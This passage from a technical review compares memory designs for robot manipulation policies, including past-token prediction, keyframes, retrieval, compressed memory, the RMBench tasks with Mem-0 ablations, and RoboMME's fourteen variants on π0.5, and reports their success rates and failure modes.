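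Torne and colleagues tested past-token prediction on four real-world tasks that depend on earlier events, such as moving exactly two scoops or replacing one mug with another. A policy without history succeeded 15% of the time. A policy with history but no past-token prediction scored almost zero on three of the four tasks, and the full method averaged 70%. The policies without history tended to choose the wrong object or miscount, while those with history but no past-token prediction tended to miss grasps.

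Past-token prediction changes how the policy uses its history, but not the mismatch between the robot's histories and the demonstrator's. Separately, Torne and colleagues made training more than ten times faster by training the image encoder on short histories, freezing it, and storing its output for every frame.

Results conflict on whether freezing that encoder helps. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that freezing the encoder itself contributed to the success. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *BPP* that freezing it substantially harmed their own policies with long histories. It is therefore uncertain how much predicting past actions helps on its own.

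### Histories that no demonstration contains

Demonstrators rarely miss a grasp, but robots often do. After a miss, a memoryless policy can continue as soon as the current view looks normal again. With a window of past frames, the miss stays in the policy's input until those frames leave the window. The policy's reaction to this unfamiliar input may produce more unfamiliar frames.

A longer window is more likely to include a frame unlike any in the demonstrations. If each step has a 1% chance of producing one, a window of w frames contains none with probability 0.99^w. That is 98% for 2 frames, 85% for 16 and 28% for 128. Real errors come in clusters, so these figures are only a guide. *MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect, in which the learned policy's histories differ more from the expert's as they get longer.

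A memoryless policy is also easier to correct. To train MemER's lower-level policy, which uses only the current image, Sridhar and colleagues placed the robot in common failure positions and recorded 10 to 15 recoveries. For a policy with a long window, each recording would have to include the events that led up to the failure. The general remedy is to have an expert label the situations the policy itself reaches, but this takes a lot of expert time.

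Some researchers think this mismatch also explains the copycat failures. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), an earlier work rejected the causal explanation and blamed covariate shift, the difference between the situations in training and those the policy reaches on its own. Under either explanation, each known case has needed its own fix so far.

Mark and colleagues tested the mismatch in a simulated task where a robot types a fixed seven-digit password on buttons that change places between episodes. The policy must know how many buttons it has pressed, so they added a training objective that made its image encoder predict this number. The encoder then counted better on unseen demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts its counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

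This is strong evidence that the problem was too few suitable histories, because the training objective specified exactly the fact the policy needed. The encoder apparently learned to count from cues that were reliable in the demonstrators' videos but not in the robot's own. However, the result comes from one simulated task.

Longer action chunks helped on the same task. Mark and colleagues read the press count from the policy's features, both on demonstrations and on the policy's own attempts. The count was 7.2 times less accurate on the policy's own attempts with chunks of 10 actions, and 2.9 times less accurate with chunks of 50. A policy trained to predict 50 actions also succeeded more often when it executed only 10 of them before taking a new observation.

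The 200-step example suggests one reason. If the action changes every 20 steps, copying the previous action predicts the next one correctly 95% of the time. But 80% of 16-action chunks and all 50-action chunks include a change, so copying no longer gives a low training error.

### Keeping a few key frames

Mark and colleagues concluded that the policy should see less of its history. Their method, Big Picture Policies, gives the policy the current frame and a few keyframes. If a robot has to put two spoonfuls of sugar in a cup and misses the sugar three times, its full history doesn't resemble any demonstration, but the frame in which the sugar falls into the cup looks much the same as in any other episode.

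For each task, a person defines the event that matters, such as "a drawer is open and its inside is visible". A vision-language model checks the wrist camera for this event once a second. The method stores a frame as a keyframe when the answer changes from no to yes, so one long event produces only one keyframe. Each answer takes 3 to 5 seconds to arrive, so during training the policy receives only keyframes that are at least 3 seconds old.

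Mark and colleagues compared four policies on a real two-armed robot. The table gives their success rates in percent.

| Task | Current frame only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
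| Replace a mug | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Average | 14.4 | 12.8 | 31.8 | 53.6 |

On the first two tasks, the policy did worse with plain history than with no history. In the marshmallow task, the policy with plain history sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper, or went back for more after a successful grasp, as though it were replaying a demonstration regardless of the camera image.

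Past-token prediction helped with the mug and the puzzle, where the arm's past movements show the stage of the task, but not with the drawers or the marshmallows, where the arm pulls back the same way whether or not the grasp succeeded.

Keyframes mainly address the mismatch between histories. They also reduce computation, cutting training time on the drawer task by 41% compared with plain history. However, the robot then depends on a separate model that can be slow or wrong. In some marshmallow trials, the model mistook an empty-handed drop for a successful one, so the robot pressed the button too early. In the mug task, perfect keyframes raised success from 60% to 70%.

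MemER learns from examples which past frames to keep. Its high-level model sees the recent frames and up to eight stored ones, and nominates frames to store. The system groups nominations that lie within five frames of one another and stores the middle frame of each group. The lower-level policy never receives the stored frames, so Mark and colleagues argue that it can't finish a subtask that itself requires memory.

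### Learning what to retrieve

Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, store the whole history and train the policy to look up what it needs. Their method, HALO, scores each past moment by how well it matches the present situation and uses only the k highest-scoring moments. Ordinary attention would give every moment at least a little weight, so all the robot's past errors would have some influence.

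The scores could still reward misleading cues, so HALO trains the same network to answer questions about the demonstrations, such as where an object was earlier. Language models write the questions and answers from text summaries of each recording, and a filter removes about a fifth of them. To answer correctly, the network must retrieve the moment that contains the fact. This training addresses misleading correlations such as copying, and the limit of k moments addresses the mismatch.

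In simulation, a standard transformer that attends to the whole history succeeded in 22% of rollouts across four tasks. Limiting it to the best-matching moments raised this to 31%, and adding the questions raised it to 41%. On five real tasks with 20 rollouts each, the average success rate rose from 36% to 55%. One of these tasks required the robot to heat a pot for up to eight minutes.

Counting remained difficult, with 26% success on the simulated task of storing a given number of objects. The best number of moments to retrieve is also unclear. Success was 40% with 4 moments, 52% with 8, 48% with 12, 33% with 16 and 44% with 24, and much of this variation is probably noise. HALO still keeps every moment, so Shah and colleagues expect the search to slow down as histories grow.

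### The cost of many images

Most newer policies convert each image into a few hundred vectors, called tokens. If a robot has three cameras and uses 256 tokens per image, the current images take 768 tokens. Adding the images from four past moments increases the total to 3,840, and adding eight increases it to 6,912. In a standard transformer, every token attends to every other one, so nine times as many tokens require about 81 times as many comparisons. The robot must finish this calculation before it runs out of actions to execute.

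Designers often save computation by sampling past frames at intervals, but sparse sampling can miss a brief event such as a button press. RoboMME includes this method among the fourteen memory designs it compares on one robot model. Designers can also have the robot execute longer chunks of actions between calculations, but it then reacts more slowly to surprises.

*VPWEM* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of longer windows on a simulated task in which a robot unloads a dishwasher. It compared diffusion policies trained with past-token prediction on windows of different lengths with the paper's own compressed memory.

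| Policy's input | Time per calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 frames | 0.17 s | 46.1% |
| 16 frames | 0.27 s | 49.1% |
| 64 frames | 0.44 s | 49.6% |
| 128 frames | 0.72 s | 40.4% |
| VPWEM: 2 recent frames and 2 memory vectors | 0.22 s | 58.3% |

In VPWEM, a frame that leaves the short window goes into a store of at most eight frames. A small network then updates the two memory vectors using its own earlier summaries and the stored frames. The summaries can keep information from frames that are no longer stored. The network learns what to remember only from the error in the predicted actions.

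On a real robot that had to return a roll of tape to its original plate, VPWEM raised success from 37% to 67% over 30 trials, while the time per calculation rose from 72 to 79 milliseconds. In another task, Lei and colleagues found that a small network could reconstruct the first observation of an episode from VPWEM's memory vectors with one-twentieth of the error it had with only the recent frames. The reconstruction grew worse as the episode went on, so the vectors gradually lose this information.

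VPWEM's clearest gain is that it needs less computation. A small, fixed-size input may also reduce copying and mismatch, but the success-rate comparison does not isolate those effects.

*NativeMEM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compresses each image separately into one token. The memory takes V · T · N · M tokens, where V is the number of cameras, T the length of the history in seconds, N the number of stored frames per second and M the number of tokens per image. For three cameras and one minute of history at three frames per second, that is 540 tokens with M = 1, as in *NativeMEM*, and 138,240 with M = 256.

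A single token can easily lose the detail that matters. Wang and colleagues therefore start with a copy of π0.5's image encoder and train it to produce tokens that help π0.5 predict the right actions. They keep π0.5 frozen during this stage. When they let it change, average success fell from 84.0% to 23.2%, because the policy reduced its training error by adjusting itself and the encoder learned little. After this stage, they train π0.5 on the target task with the stored history.

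Across five simulated tasks with 100 trials each, NativeMEM succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the best competing method. On three real tasks, it succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 34.7%. It could process about 200 past frames within 100 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues also gave π0.5 four past frames at full resolution. On three of the simulated tasks, this version averaged 16%, about the same as π0.5 without history, while NativeMEM averaged 79%. The four frames may not have included the event that mattered. When a robot had to return a block to its original pad, NativeMEM succeeded every time with the full history, but in only 18% of trials with just the last 2, 4 or 6 seconds.

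NativeMEM makes a long history easier to process but does little to shorten it, so the policy could still copy its past actions or meet histories unlike those in training. Its high scores suggest that neither problem did much harm on these tasks. Predicting actions in chunks of 50 and training the tokens on roughly 4,000 varied recordings may have helped, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

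### When a plain long window works

Agarwal and colleagues doubt that long windows are as fragile as earlier work suggested. In simulation, they trained nearly 200 diffusion policies with windows of up to 80 steps, varying the task, the amount of data and the network design. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, moves away, and then pushes the block back to the side it came from, so it has to remember which side that was.

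Policies with long windows did poorly on this task when trained on half the usual number of demonstrations, but with the usual number or more they did well, and clearly better than policies with short windows. Half the data was enough when the robot grasped the block, a more stable movement than pushing it.

Agarwal and colleagues also scored movement and memory separately. Most policies that moved the block to the centre and back returned it to the correct side. Failures came mainly from poor pushing, which suggests that the long window made the movement harder to learn, even though the policy could remember the side.

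The choice of network also mattered. A diffusion transformer, the type Torne and colleagues had used, collapsed with long windows in many cases. A convolutional network that takes in past frames through attention held up much better, especially when data was scarce.

With that second design, a real robot learned from 100 demonstrations to move exactly two scoops of marshmallows, using a plain window of 92 steps. Plain history reached only 25% on a similar task tested by Mark and colleagues, who also used a diffusion transformer, though the robots and scenes differed. On their mug task, plain history caught up with keyframes once there were enough demonstrations, although the first added demonstrations made it worse.

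To cope with limited data, Agarwal and colleagues train one policy on windows of many lengths, so that it learns the movement from short histories and uses longer ones where they help. With half the usual data, its success rate was 1.25 to 2 times that of the best plain window, depending on the task. All the windows cover a continuous recent stretch of the episode, and the experiments do not test histories of several minutes.

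## RMBench: how many past observations a task requires

How much of the past a policy needs depends on the task, and for years the standard tests of robot policies required almost none. Tasks in three of these tests, the simulated benchmarks LIBERO, RLBench and CALVIN, can involve many steps, but Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining* that the robot can nearly always infer the next step from what it currently sees. For example, a robot told to open a drawer can see whether the drawer is open, but a robot told to salt a soup may be unable to see whether it has already done so, because the soup can look the same before and after. The older benchmarks contain few tasks like salting the soup, so a policy without memory performs almost as well on them as one with memory.

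Published scores support this. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected results on LIBERO's four groups of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, which has no memory, averaged 97.1%, while MemoryVLA averaged 96.7% and CronusVLA 97.0%. Even on the group of long tasks, OpenVLA-OFT was slightly ahead of both. *DRAM* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeds in 97.5% of LIBERO trials without memory and in 99.0% with an added recurrent memory. Memory can therefore add at most 2.5 points to π0.5's LIBERO average.

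*RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces nine tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, all of which require memory, and proposes a measure of how much memory each one requires. π0.5 averages 10.4% on these tasks.

### Task Memory Complexity

The measure counts past observations. Let Mₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ be a memory that holds information from at most k past observations, which can come from any earlier moments and need not be consecutive. The Task Memory Complexity of a task is the smallest m ≥ 0 for which some optimal policy π* satisfies

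π*(aₜ | hₜ) = π*(aₜ | Mₜ⁽ᵐ⁾) at every step t.

RMBench labels tasks by how many past observations they require. The current observation does not count because it is always available. M(0) tasks need no memory, M(1) tasks need one past observation, and M(n) tasks need several.

Put Back Block is M(1). Four pads surround a central spot, and a block lies on one of them. The robot moves the block to the centre, presses a button and returns the block to its original pad. Once the block is at the centre, the view is the same wherever it came from, but one frame from the start of the episode shows the original pad. A policy that guessed the pad and did everything else perfectly would succeed 25% of the time. *Mem-TTT* (2026) shows that the robot's choice of pad depends on its memory. When the robot received stored memory from an episode in which the block had started on another pad, it returned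 the block to that other pad in all 100 trials.

Blocks Ranking Try is an M(n) task. Three coloured blocks start in a random order, and the robot has to find the correct order by arranging them, pressing a button to check, and trying again if the order is wrong. There are six possible orders. A robot that forgets its attempts and guesses at random needs six tries on average, while one that never repeats a failed order needs 3.5 on average and six at most. Before a sixth try, the robot must know which five orders failed. The current view shows the latest one, so it has to remember the other four.

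Cover Blocks requires two past observations, though the need for the second can be easy to miss. The robot covers a red, a green and a blue block from left to right, then uncovers them in the order red, green, blue. An image from the start shows which colour is under each cover. However, if the red block is on the right, the camera shows two covers and a red block at two points in the task, first after the robot has covered two blocks and again after it has covered all three and uncovered the red one. The robot needs a second stored image, with all three covers in place, to know whether to cover the red block or uncover the green one. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore label the task M(n), although Yin and colleagues describe it as recalling a single past event.

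The number of past observations a task requires is a poor measure of how much information the robot must remember. Wiping a plate ten times would be M(9), because the robot needs nine earlier views of the clean plate to recognise the tenth wipe as the last, though a counter with ten values fits into four bits. An image of a crowded table may hold far more information and still count as one observation.

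The definition also requires only that some optimal policy needs that little memory, and an unusual policy may need less than the label suggests. The plate, for example, becomes an M(0) task if the robot records the count in its arm's resting position. In Blocks Ranking Try, a robot could try the block orders in a fixed cycle. The current order would then determine which one to try next, and the robot would only have to know whether it had just pressed the button. If the demonstrations follow such a pattern, it would help explain why QwenOFT, a baseline with no explicit memory, has the best score on this task in *RMBench*, 37% against 18% for the memory policy that Chen, Wang and colleagues built.

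RMBench also reports that ten annotators applied the labels to 50 tasks from DROID and AgiBot, two existing collections of real-robot demonstrations. They agreed in 96% of cases, and every task fitted one of the labels. This supports the claim that people can apply the labels consistently. The paper doesn't report how many tasks received each label, though, so the result doesn't show how often real tasks need memory. High agreement would also be easy to reach if nearly all 50 tasks were M(0).

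### Mem-0

Chen, Wang and colleagues built their own policy, Mem-0, from separable parts so that they could remove one at a time. It consists of a planner, which is a vision-language model that writes down the next subtask, and an executor, which turns the current subtask into movements. Between them they have three kinds of memory:

- The anchor frame is the image from the moment the current subtask began. The executor keeps it until the subtask ends.
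- The sliding window holds the executor's most recent images, 30 of them in one released configuration.
- The record of finished subtasks holds a short description of each one and the image taken as it ended. The planner uses this record.

The executor compresses each image into one vector. It uses the current image's vector to look up related information in the anchor and, separately, in the window. The two results and a vector for the subtask's text then guide a diffusion network, which generates 30 actions.

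A small network called the subtask end classifier receives the same three vectors and predicts at every step whether the subtask is finished. After eight positive predictions in a row, Mem-0 adds the subtask to the record, empties the anchor and the window, and runs the planner again. The planner receives the first image of the episode, the overall goal and the record. A task with ten subtasks so needs about ten planner runs, rather than one at every step.

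On M(1) tasks, Mem-0 does not use the planner. It treats the whole episode as one subtask, so the anchor is the first image, which in Put Back Block shows the original pad.

The anchor and the window cover different needs, and a single way of sampling the past may not serve both. Chen, Tan and colleagues gave the VLA GR00T-N1.5 three past frames at a fixed spacing. With 40 steps between frames, it succeeded in 60% of trials on a task that required remembering the original order of a stack of blocks, but in none on a task that required counting two flashes of a lamp. With 20 steps between frames, it succeeded in 18% of trials on the stack task and 74% on the lamp task. The wider spacing reached back to the start of the episode but could skip a flash. Success on the lamp task also rose to 60% at a spacing of 50 steps and fell to 2% at 60, so it seems to depend heavily on whether the frames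 happen to line up with the flashes. Their own policy, which learns to detect and store key moments, succeeded in 70% of trials on the stack task and 100% on the lamp task.

### Results on the nine tasks

Each policy trained on 50 demonstrations per task and then attempted each task 100 times. Mem-0's success rate averaged 42.0%, compared with 19.4% for MemoryVLA, which uses a bank of merged features, and 10.4% for π0.5. The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5 and Mem-0.

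| Task | Label | What the current view can hide | π0.5 | Mem-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and Pick Up | M(1) | Which object the robot saw on a shelf | 9 | 4 |
| Rearrange Blocks | M(1) | Which block started in the middle | 13 | 89 |
| Put Back Block | M(1) | Which pad the block came from | 11 | 90 |
| Swap Blocks | M(1) | Where each block started | 24 | 67 |
| Swap T | M(1) | Where each T-shaped block started, and its angle | 15 | 14 |
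| Battery Try | M(n) | Which ways of inserting two batteries have failed | 16 | 28 |
| Blocks Ranking Try | M(n) | Which orders have failed | 6 | 18 |
| Cover Blocks | M(n) | Which block is under each cover | 0 | 68 |
| Press Button | M(n) | How many presses the robot has made | 0 | 0 |

π0.5 scored below the 25% that guessing could achieve on Put Back Block, so it must often have failed before it had to choose a pad. Mem-0's advantage is much larger than sampling noise on four tasks: Rearrange Blocks, Put Back Block, Swap Blocks and Cover Blocks. With 100 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval is at most about ±10 points per score, which makes the difference on Battery Try uncertain.

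Later runs gave similar averages. *ReflexMem* (2026) reran the released Mem-0 on the M(1) tasks and got 53.0%, against the published 52.8%, using only ten starting set-ups per task, each run twice. A retrained *Mem-0 Execution Module* averaged 28.5% on the M(n) tasks, the same as the original. Another *Mem-0 Execution Module*, trained on all five M(1) tasks together, averaged 56.6% and succeeded in every trial of Put Back Block.

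### Removing one memory at a time

The ablations show what each part of Mem-0 contributes. The last column gives the scores when the simulator, instead of the classifier, signalled the end of each subtask. All figures are success rates in percent, and a dash marks a condition that does not apply to M(1) tasks.

| Task | Full Mem-0 | No anchor | No window | No record | Correct end signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
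| Observe and Pick Up | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| Rearrange Blocks | 89 | 73 | 62 | – | – |
| Put Back Block | 90 | 35 | 78 | – | – |
| Swap Blocks | 67 | 15 | 39 | – | – |
| Swap T | 14 | 7 | 20 | – | – |
| **M(1) average** | 52.8 | 26.8 | 40.4 | – | – |
| Battery Try | 28 | 14 | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Blocks Ranking Try | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| Cover Blocks | 68 | 92 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Press Button | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
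| **M(n) average** | 28.5 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 4.8 | 45.3 |

Without the anchor, success on Put Back Block fell from 90% to 35%, which is not far above guessing. The window still held recent images, but the start of the episode had dropped out of it by the time the robot had to choose a pad. The window, unlike the anchor, shows what the arm has just been doing. Removing it did more harm in Rearrange Blocks, where the robot then often pressed the button again.

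On the M(n) tasks, Mem-0 depends mainly on the record of finished subtasks. Without it the average fell to 4.8%, slightly below π0.5's 5.5%.

Removing the anchor hardly changed the M(n) average, but individual tasks changed a lot in opposite directions. Blocks Ranking Try fell from 18% to 0%, and Cover Blocks rose from 68% to 92%. The design of Mem-0 suggests why the anchor doesn't help in Cover Blocks. When the robot begins to uncover the red block, the anchor image shows three closed covers and no sign of the colours. The planner has the first image of the episode and can work out which cover to lift.

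One likely reason the anchor did harm is that the classifier uses it as an input. When the simulator supplied the end signals, the full policy also reached 92% with the anchor in place, so the anchor probably interfered with the classifier rather than the arm. This fits the failures that Chen, Wang and colleagues describe on this task, in which the classifier failed to detect that the robot had finished uncovering a block, so the instruction stayed the same and the robot moved erratically.

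### Knowing when a subtask has ended

Giving Mem-0 correct end signals raised its M(n) average from 28.5% to 45.3%, more than any other change. The planner's memory is only as accurate as the classifier that updates it. If the classifier signals the end of a press that missed the button, the memory counts that press and the robot stops one short, and if it overlooks a successful press, the robot presses again. Chen, Wang and colleagues observed both failures in Press Button.

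Each subtask adds another chance for such an error. In Blocks Ranking Try, where one error fails the whole episode, correct signals raised success from 18% to 45%. Without them, the classifier sometimes registered a press late, so one arm stayed at the button while the other reached for the blocks.

More than half of the rollouts still failed with perfect signals. Success on Battery Try rose only from 28% to 30%, because the robot often gripped a battery badly or pushed it into the holder at the wrong angle. Mem-0 also failed 86% of the time on Press Button, where the planner could still miscount and the arm could miss the button.

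### Extra labels

RMBench supplies a written description of the current subtask for every recorded step. On the M(n) tasks, Mem-0 also used these labels to learn what to do next and when a subtask ends, while the baselines learned without any division into subtasks. Mem-0's lead over π0.5 on these tasks, 28.5% to 5.5%, therefore reflects both its memory and the labels.

Labels alone did not produce the gain, since Mem-0 without its record had the same labels and scored 4.8%. But these results don't show how well π0.5 would have done if it had also learned from the labels. The comparison on M(1) tasks, where Mem-0 scored 52.8% and π0.5 scored 14.4%, is cleaner because Mem-0 did not divide those tasks into subtasks. The two policies still differ in network design and pretraining.

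Later work shows that a policy can do well without labels for what to store. In *Endogenous and Exogenous Memory for World Action Models*, Gong, Barannikov and colleagues (2026) reached 81.7% on RMBench with EM-WAM, a network that predicts future video together with the robot's actions. EM-WAM keeps a past frame in full when its internal signals indicate that the frame contains something new, and compresses the others.

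### Tasks that memory did not solve

Some of Mem-0's lowest scores have little to do with forgetting. In Observe and Pick Up, the robot sees an object on a shelf, the object disappears from view, and the robot must pick the matching one from the table. Mem-0 often chose an object of similar colour or shape. In Swap T, it often placed the two T-shaped blocks at the wrong position or angle.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also traced the failures on Press Button to vision. A pressed button looks almost the same as an unpressed one, and they argued that memory could not make up for detail that the image encoder had lost. Later results suggest that this limit came from Mem-0 rather than the task. Yin and colleagues' policy, SimpleMemVLA, succeeded in all 100 rollouts of Press Button and averaged 94.0% across the nine tasks. It passes a long stretch of past frames to a vision-language model as ordinary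 video with time stamps. The model writes one sentence about the current subtask, and the network that generates actions receives information about the past only through the model's internal representation of that sentence. A sequence of frames may show that the arm pressed the button, even when a single image of the button does not.

SimpleMemVLA also scored 93% on Swap T and 90% on Battery Try. Its weakest task was Observe and Pick Up, at 65%, which supports the view that recognising the object is the hard part of that task. SimpleMemVLA also learned from subtask labels written by another vision-language model, and it starts from a different pretrained model, so the rise from 42.0% to 94.0% can't be attributed to video memory alone. *ReflexMem* includes a more controlled comparison on the M(1) tasks. The same policy's score fell from 88.0% to 26.0% when its stored task state was removed,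 though each condition had only 50 episodes.

### On real robots

Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained and tested Mem-0 on a real two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations and 40 attempts for each of three tasks. Its average success rate was 22.5%, compared with 5.8% for π0.5. Mem-0 succeeded in 37.5% of attempts at Rearrange Blocks and 12.5% at Cover Blocks, compared with 7.5% and 0% for π0.5. On Put Back Block, Mem-0 succeeded seven times (17.5%) and π0.5 four times (10.0%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

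Mem-0 had scored 90% on Put Back Block in simulation. On the real robot, most failures came from imprecise handling of the blocks. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because human demonstrations vary more in movement than the simulator's scripted ones, and because Mem-0 had no earlier training on robot data. With more demonstrations, Yin and colleagues reached 70.0% on a real Put Back Block and 58.3% on Cover Blocks, and their failures were also mainly missed grasps.

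Real-world trials by Gong and colleagues show that a middling score can result from a specific gap in what a policy remembers. On Cover Blocks, EM-WAM succeeded in all 30 trials, while LingBot-VA, a similar model that keeps every past frame, succeeded in 16. In 12 of its 14 failures, LingBot-VA uncovered the red block correctly and then chose the wrong cover for green. It seemed to follow a fixed rule, lifting the middle cover if red had been at one side and the left cover if red had been in the middle. That rule works for three of the six possible arrangements, so a policy that remembers only where red was would succeed about half the time.

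### When the stored fact goes out of date

In RMBench, what the robot sees early in an episode generally stays true until the end. The target in Put Back Block never changes, so storing one good frame is enough. Gong and colleagues criticise most memory benchmarks for this and built RMBench-Dynamic, a set of eight tasks in which something unexpected happens during the episode. In their version of Put Back Block, an indicator may light up briefly while the robot presses the button, in which case the block belongs on a different mat. In their Press Button, some presses have no effect, and the robot has to notice and press again.

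LingBot-VA's average fell from 77.1% on RMBench to 44.6% on RMBench-Dynamic, and EM-WAM's fell from 81.7% to 58.8%. The tasks differ in more than the unexpected event, so the drop is only a rough measure of how hard it is to revise a memory. EM-WAM succeeded in 98% of rollouts on the task where the indicator could change the target, but in only 15% on the task where some presses had no effect. No other policy in the comparison did better on the second task.

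## RoboMME: fourteen memory designs on one robot model

Most of the comparisons so far are between models that differ in network design and training as well as memory. In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by adding fourteen memory designs to a single model, π0.5, and testing them all on the same tasks.

### Sixteen tasks in four groups

The tasks run in simulation, with one arm at a table, one camera in front and one on the wrist. The 1,600 demonstrations, 100 per task, average 481 steps. The scripted planner that produced them sometimes moves the arm slightly off course and then corrects it, so the demonstrations include some recoveries from errors.

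- Counting: the robot repeats an action a set number of times. In PickXTimes it picks up a cube and places it on a target, for example three times, and then presses a button. In SwingXTimes it carries a cube back and forth between two targets. In BinFill it puts a set number of cubes into a bin. In StopCube it presses a button at the moment a moving cube reaches a target for, say, the third time.
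- Permanence: containers cover coloured cubes, and the robot has to uncover the right one. In two of the four tasks the containers also change places.
- Reference: an earlier event identifies the right object or place. The robot may have to pick up the cubes that lit up briefly, or put a cube on the third target that it occupied in a video.
- Imitation: the robot receives a video and has to repeat the movement in it. In PatternLock it traces a pattern, in RouteStick it steers around a row of sticks, and in InsertPeg it pushes the same end of the same peg into the same side of a box.

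Nine of the sixteen tasks begin with a video, which is no longer available once the robot starts to move.

### Three kinds of memory

The first kind consists of language subgoals. A separate vision-language model writes the next step as a short instruction, and π0.5 receives it together with the task. The vision-language model uses the current image, the subgoals it has already written and the opening video, if there is one. A simple subgoal might be "pick up the green cube", while a grounded one adds the cube's position in the image. Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on labelled examples to write subgoals. They also tried prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro without extra training.

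Another approach stores visual tokens, the vectors that π0.5's image encoder produces from past frames. One variant, frame sampling, keeps 32 frames spaced evenly over the episode so far, with 16 tokens for each. In an episode of average length, that is one frame every 15 steps. The other, token dropping, keeps the first frame and the patches that changed most in later frames.

The remaining designs use a recurrent state, a summary of fixed size that the network updates with every new frame. One of them, the recurrent memory transformer, holds 512 vectors, which draw on the new frame and on one another at each update. The other, test-time training, stores the past in the weights W of a small network and changes them while the robot works:

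Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; oₜ),

where ℓ is a training error that the network can compute from the observation oₜ alone and η is the step size. What the small network outputs for the latest frames then depends on all the frames that have changed its weights.

Dai and colleagues capped the stored or recurrent memory at 512 tokens, the number π0.5 uses for its two current images, so no design could outperform the others simply by keeping more tokens.

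### Three ways to connect memory to the model

Subgoals are text, so π0.5 can take them as part of its instruction, but visual tokens and recurrent states need a new connection to the model. π0.5 consists of a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller action network that generates the action chunk.

The simplest connection, memory as context, appends the 512 memory tokens to the 576 ordinary input tokens. It adds no parameters, but the vision-language model has to process memory and the current scene together, which can disturb what it learned in pretraining.

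Memory as modulator leaves the vision-language model alone. In every layer of the action network, the action features s look up relevant information in the memory tokens. A small network turns the result into a scale γ and a shift β, which adjust the features:

ŝ = γ ⊙ Norm(s) + β.

Training starts with γ = 1 and β = 0, so the memory has no effect at first. This connection adds about 80 million parameters to a 3.2-billion-parameter model.

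Memory as expert adds a third network, with about 190 million parameters, that processes only the memory tokens. The action network receives information from both this network and the vision-language model, but those two do not exchange information.

Of the 14 variants, two use subgoals, one for each kind. Six store visual tokens, in two ways with three connections each. The other six use two recurrent designs, also with three connections each.

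### Average results

Dai and colleagues tested each variant on 50 new episodes per task and averaged the results over nine runs. The robot executed 16 actions before each new observation. The table also includes MemER, which stores selected past images and writes subgoals, and SAM2Act+, an earlier policy with a memory bank.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 without memory | 17.9% |
| π0.5 with its past actions as text | 19.7% |
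| Recurrent state, six variants | 18.1% to 22.4% |
| SAM2Act+ | 21.4% |
| Simple subgoals, trained writer | 29.0% |
| Grounded subgoals, trained writer | 32.7% |
| Visual tokens as context | 30.7% (sampling), 34.5% (dropping) |
| Visual tokens through an expert | 36.3% (sampling), 34.9% (dropping) |
| Visual tokens as modulator | 44.5% (sampling), 38.0% (dropping) |
| MemER | 42.4% |
| Correct grounded subgoals from the simulator | 84.1% |
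| Humans choosing high-level actions | 90.5% |

The score without memory is probably not specific to one training run, because *T²Mem* (2026) reports 16.4% on the same tasks for a policy in its first training stage, before it has a memory.

Dai and colleagues think the modulator did best because it changes π0.5 least. Its advantage comes mostly from a few tasks that begin with a video. With frame sampling, it succeeded in 54% of PatternLock episodes and 67% of RouteStick episodes, compared with less than 20% for the other two connections. On the counting tasks, the separate expert did slightly better than the modulator, succeeding in 66.8% of episodes compared with 65.2%.

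Visual tokens also require less computation than language. The variant with grounded subgoals needed about three times as much as π0.5, and MemER nearly five times as much, because both run a second large model. Writing subgoals less often would reduce this overhead.

### Where each kind of memory helped

Success rates differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives success rates, in percent, for the variant of each kind with the highest average, for MemER, and for runs that used correct subgoals from the simulator.

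| Task | π0.5 | Grounded subgoals | Visual tokens | Recurrent state | MemER | Correct subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickXTimes | 42.9 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 63.8 | 79.3 | 100.0 |
| SwingXTimes | 35.6 | 7.3 | 92.0 | 41.3 | 59.3 | 100.0 |
| StopCube | 6.7 | 0.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| VideoUnmask | 20.4 | 88.7 | 32.7 | 31.8 | 81.3 | 98.8 |
| ButtonUnmask | 22.2 | 24.0 | 25.1 | 22.4 | 72.0 | 95.0 |
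| PickHighlight | 11.3 | 15.1 | 22.9 | 12.2 | 70.7 | 83.3 |
| InsertPeg | 1.6 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| PatternLock | 2.9 | 6.7 | 53.6 | 3.1 | 16.7 | 97.0 |
| RouteStick | 4.7 | 6.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 55.6 |

The table only partly supports Dai and colleagues' conclusion that language is best for counting. Subgoals worked very well on PickXTimes, where each round ends with the cube back on the table and the list of earlier subgoals records how many rounds are finished. In SwingXTimes, where the cube stays in the gripper and no single image marks the end of a round, the trained writer did worse than no memory. Over the four counting tasks, visual tokens averaged 65.2% and the better kind of subgoal averaged 44.6%.

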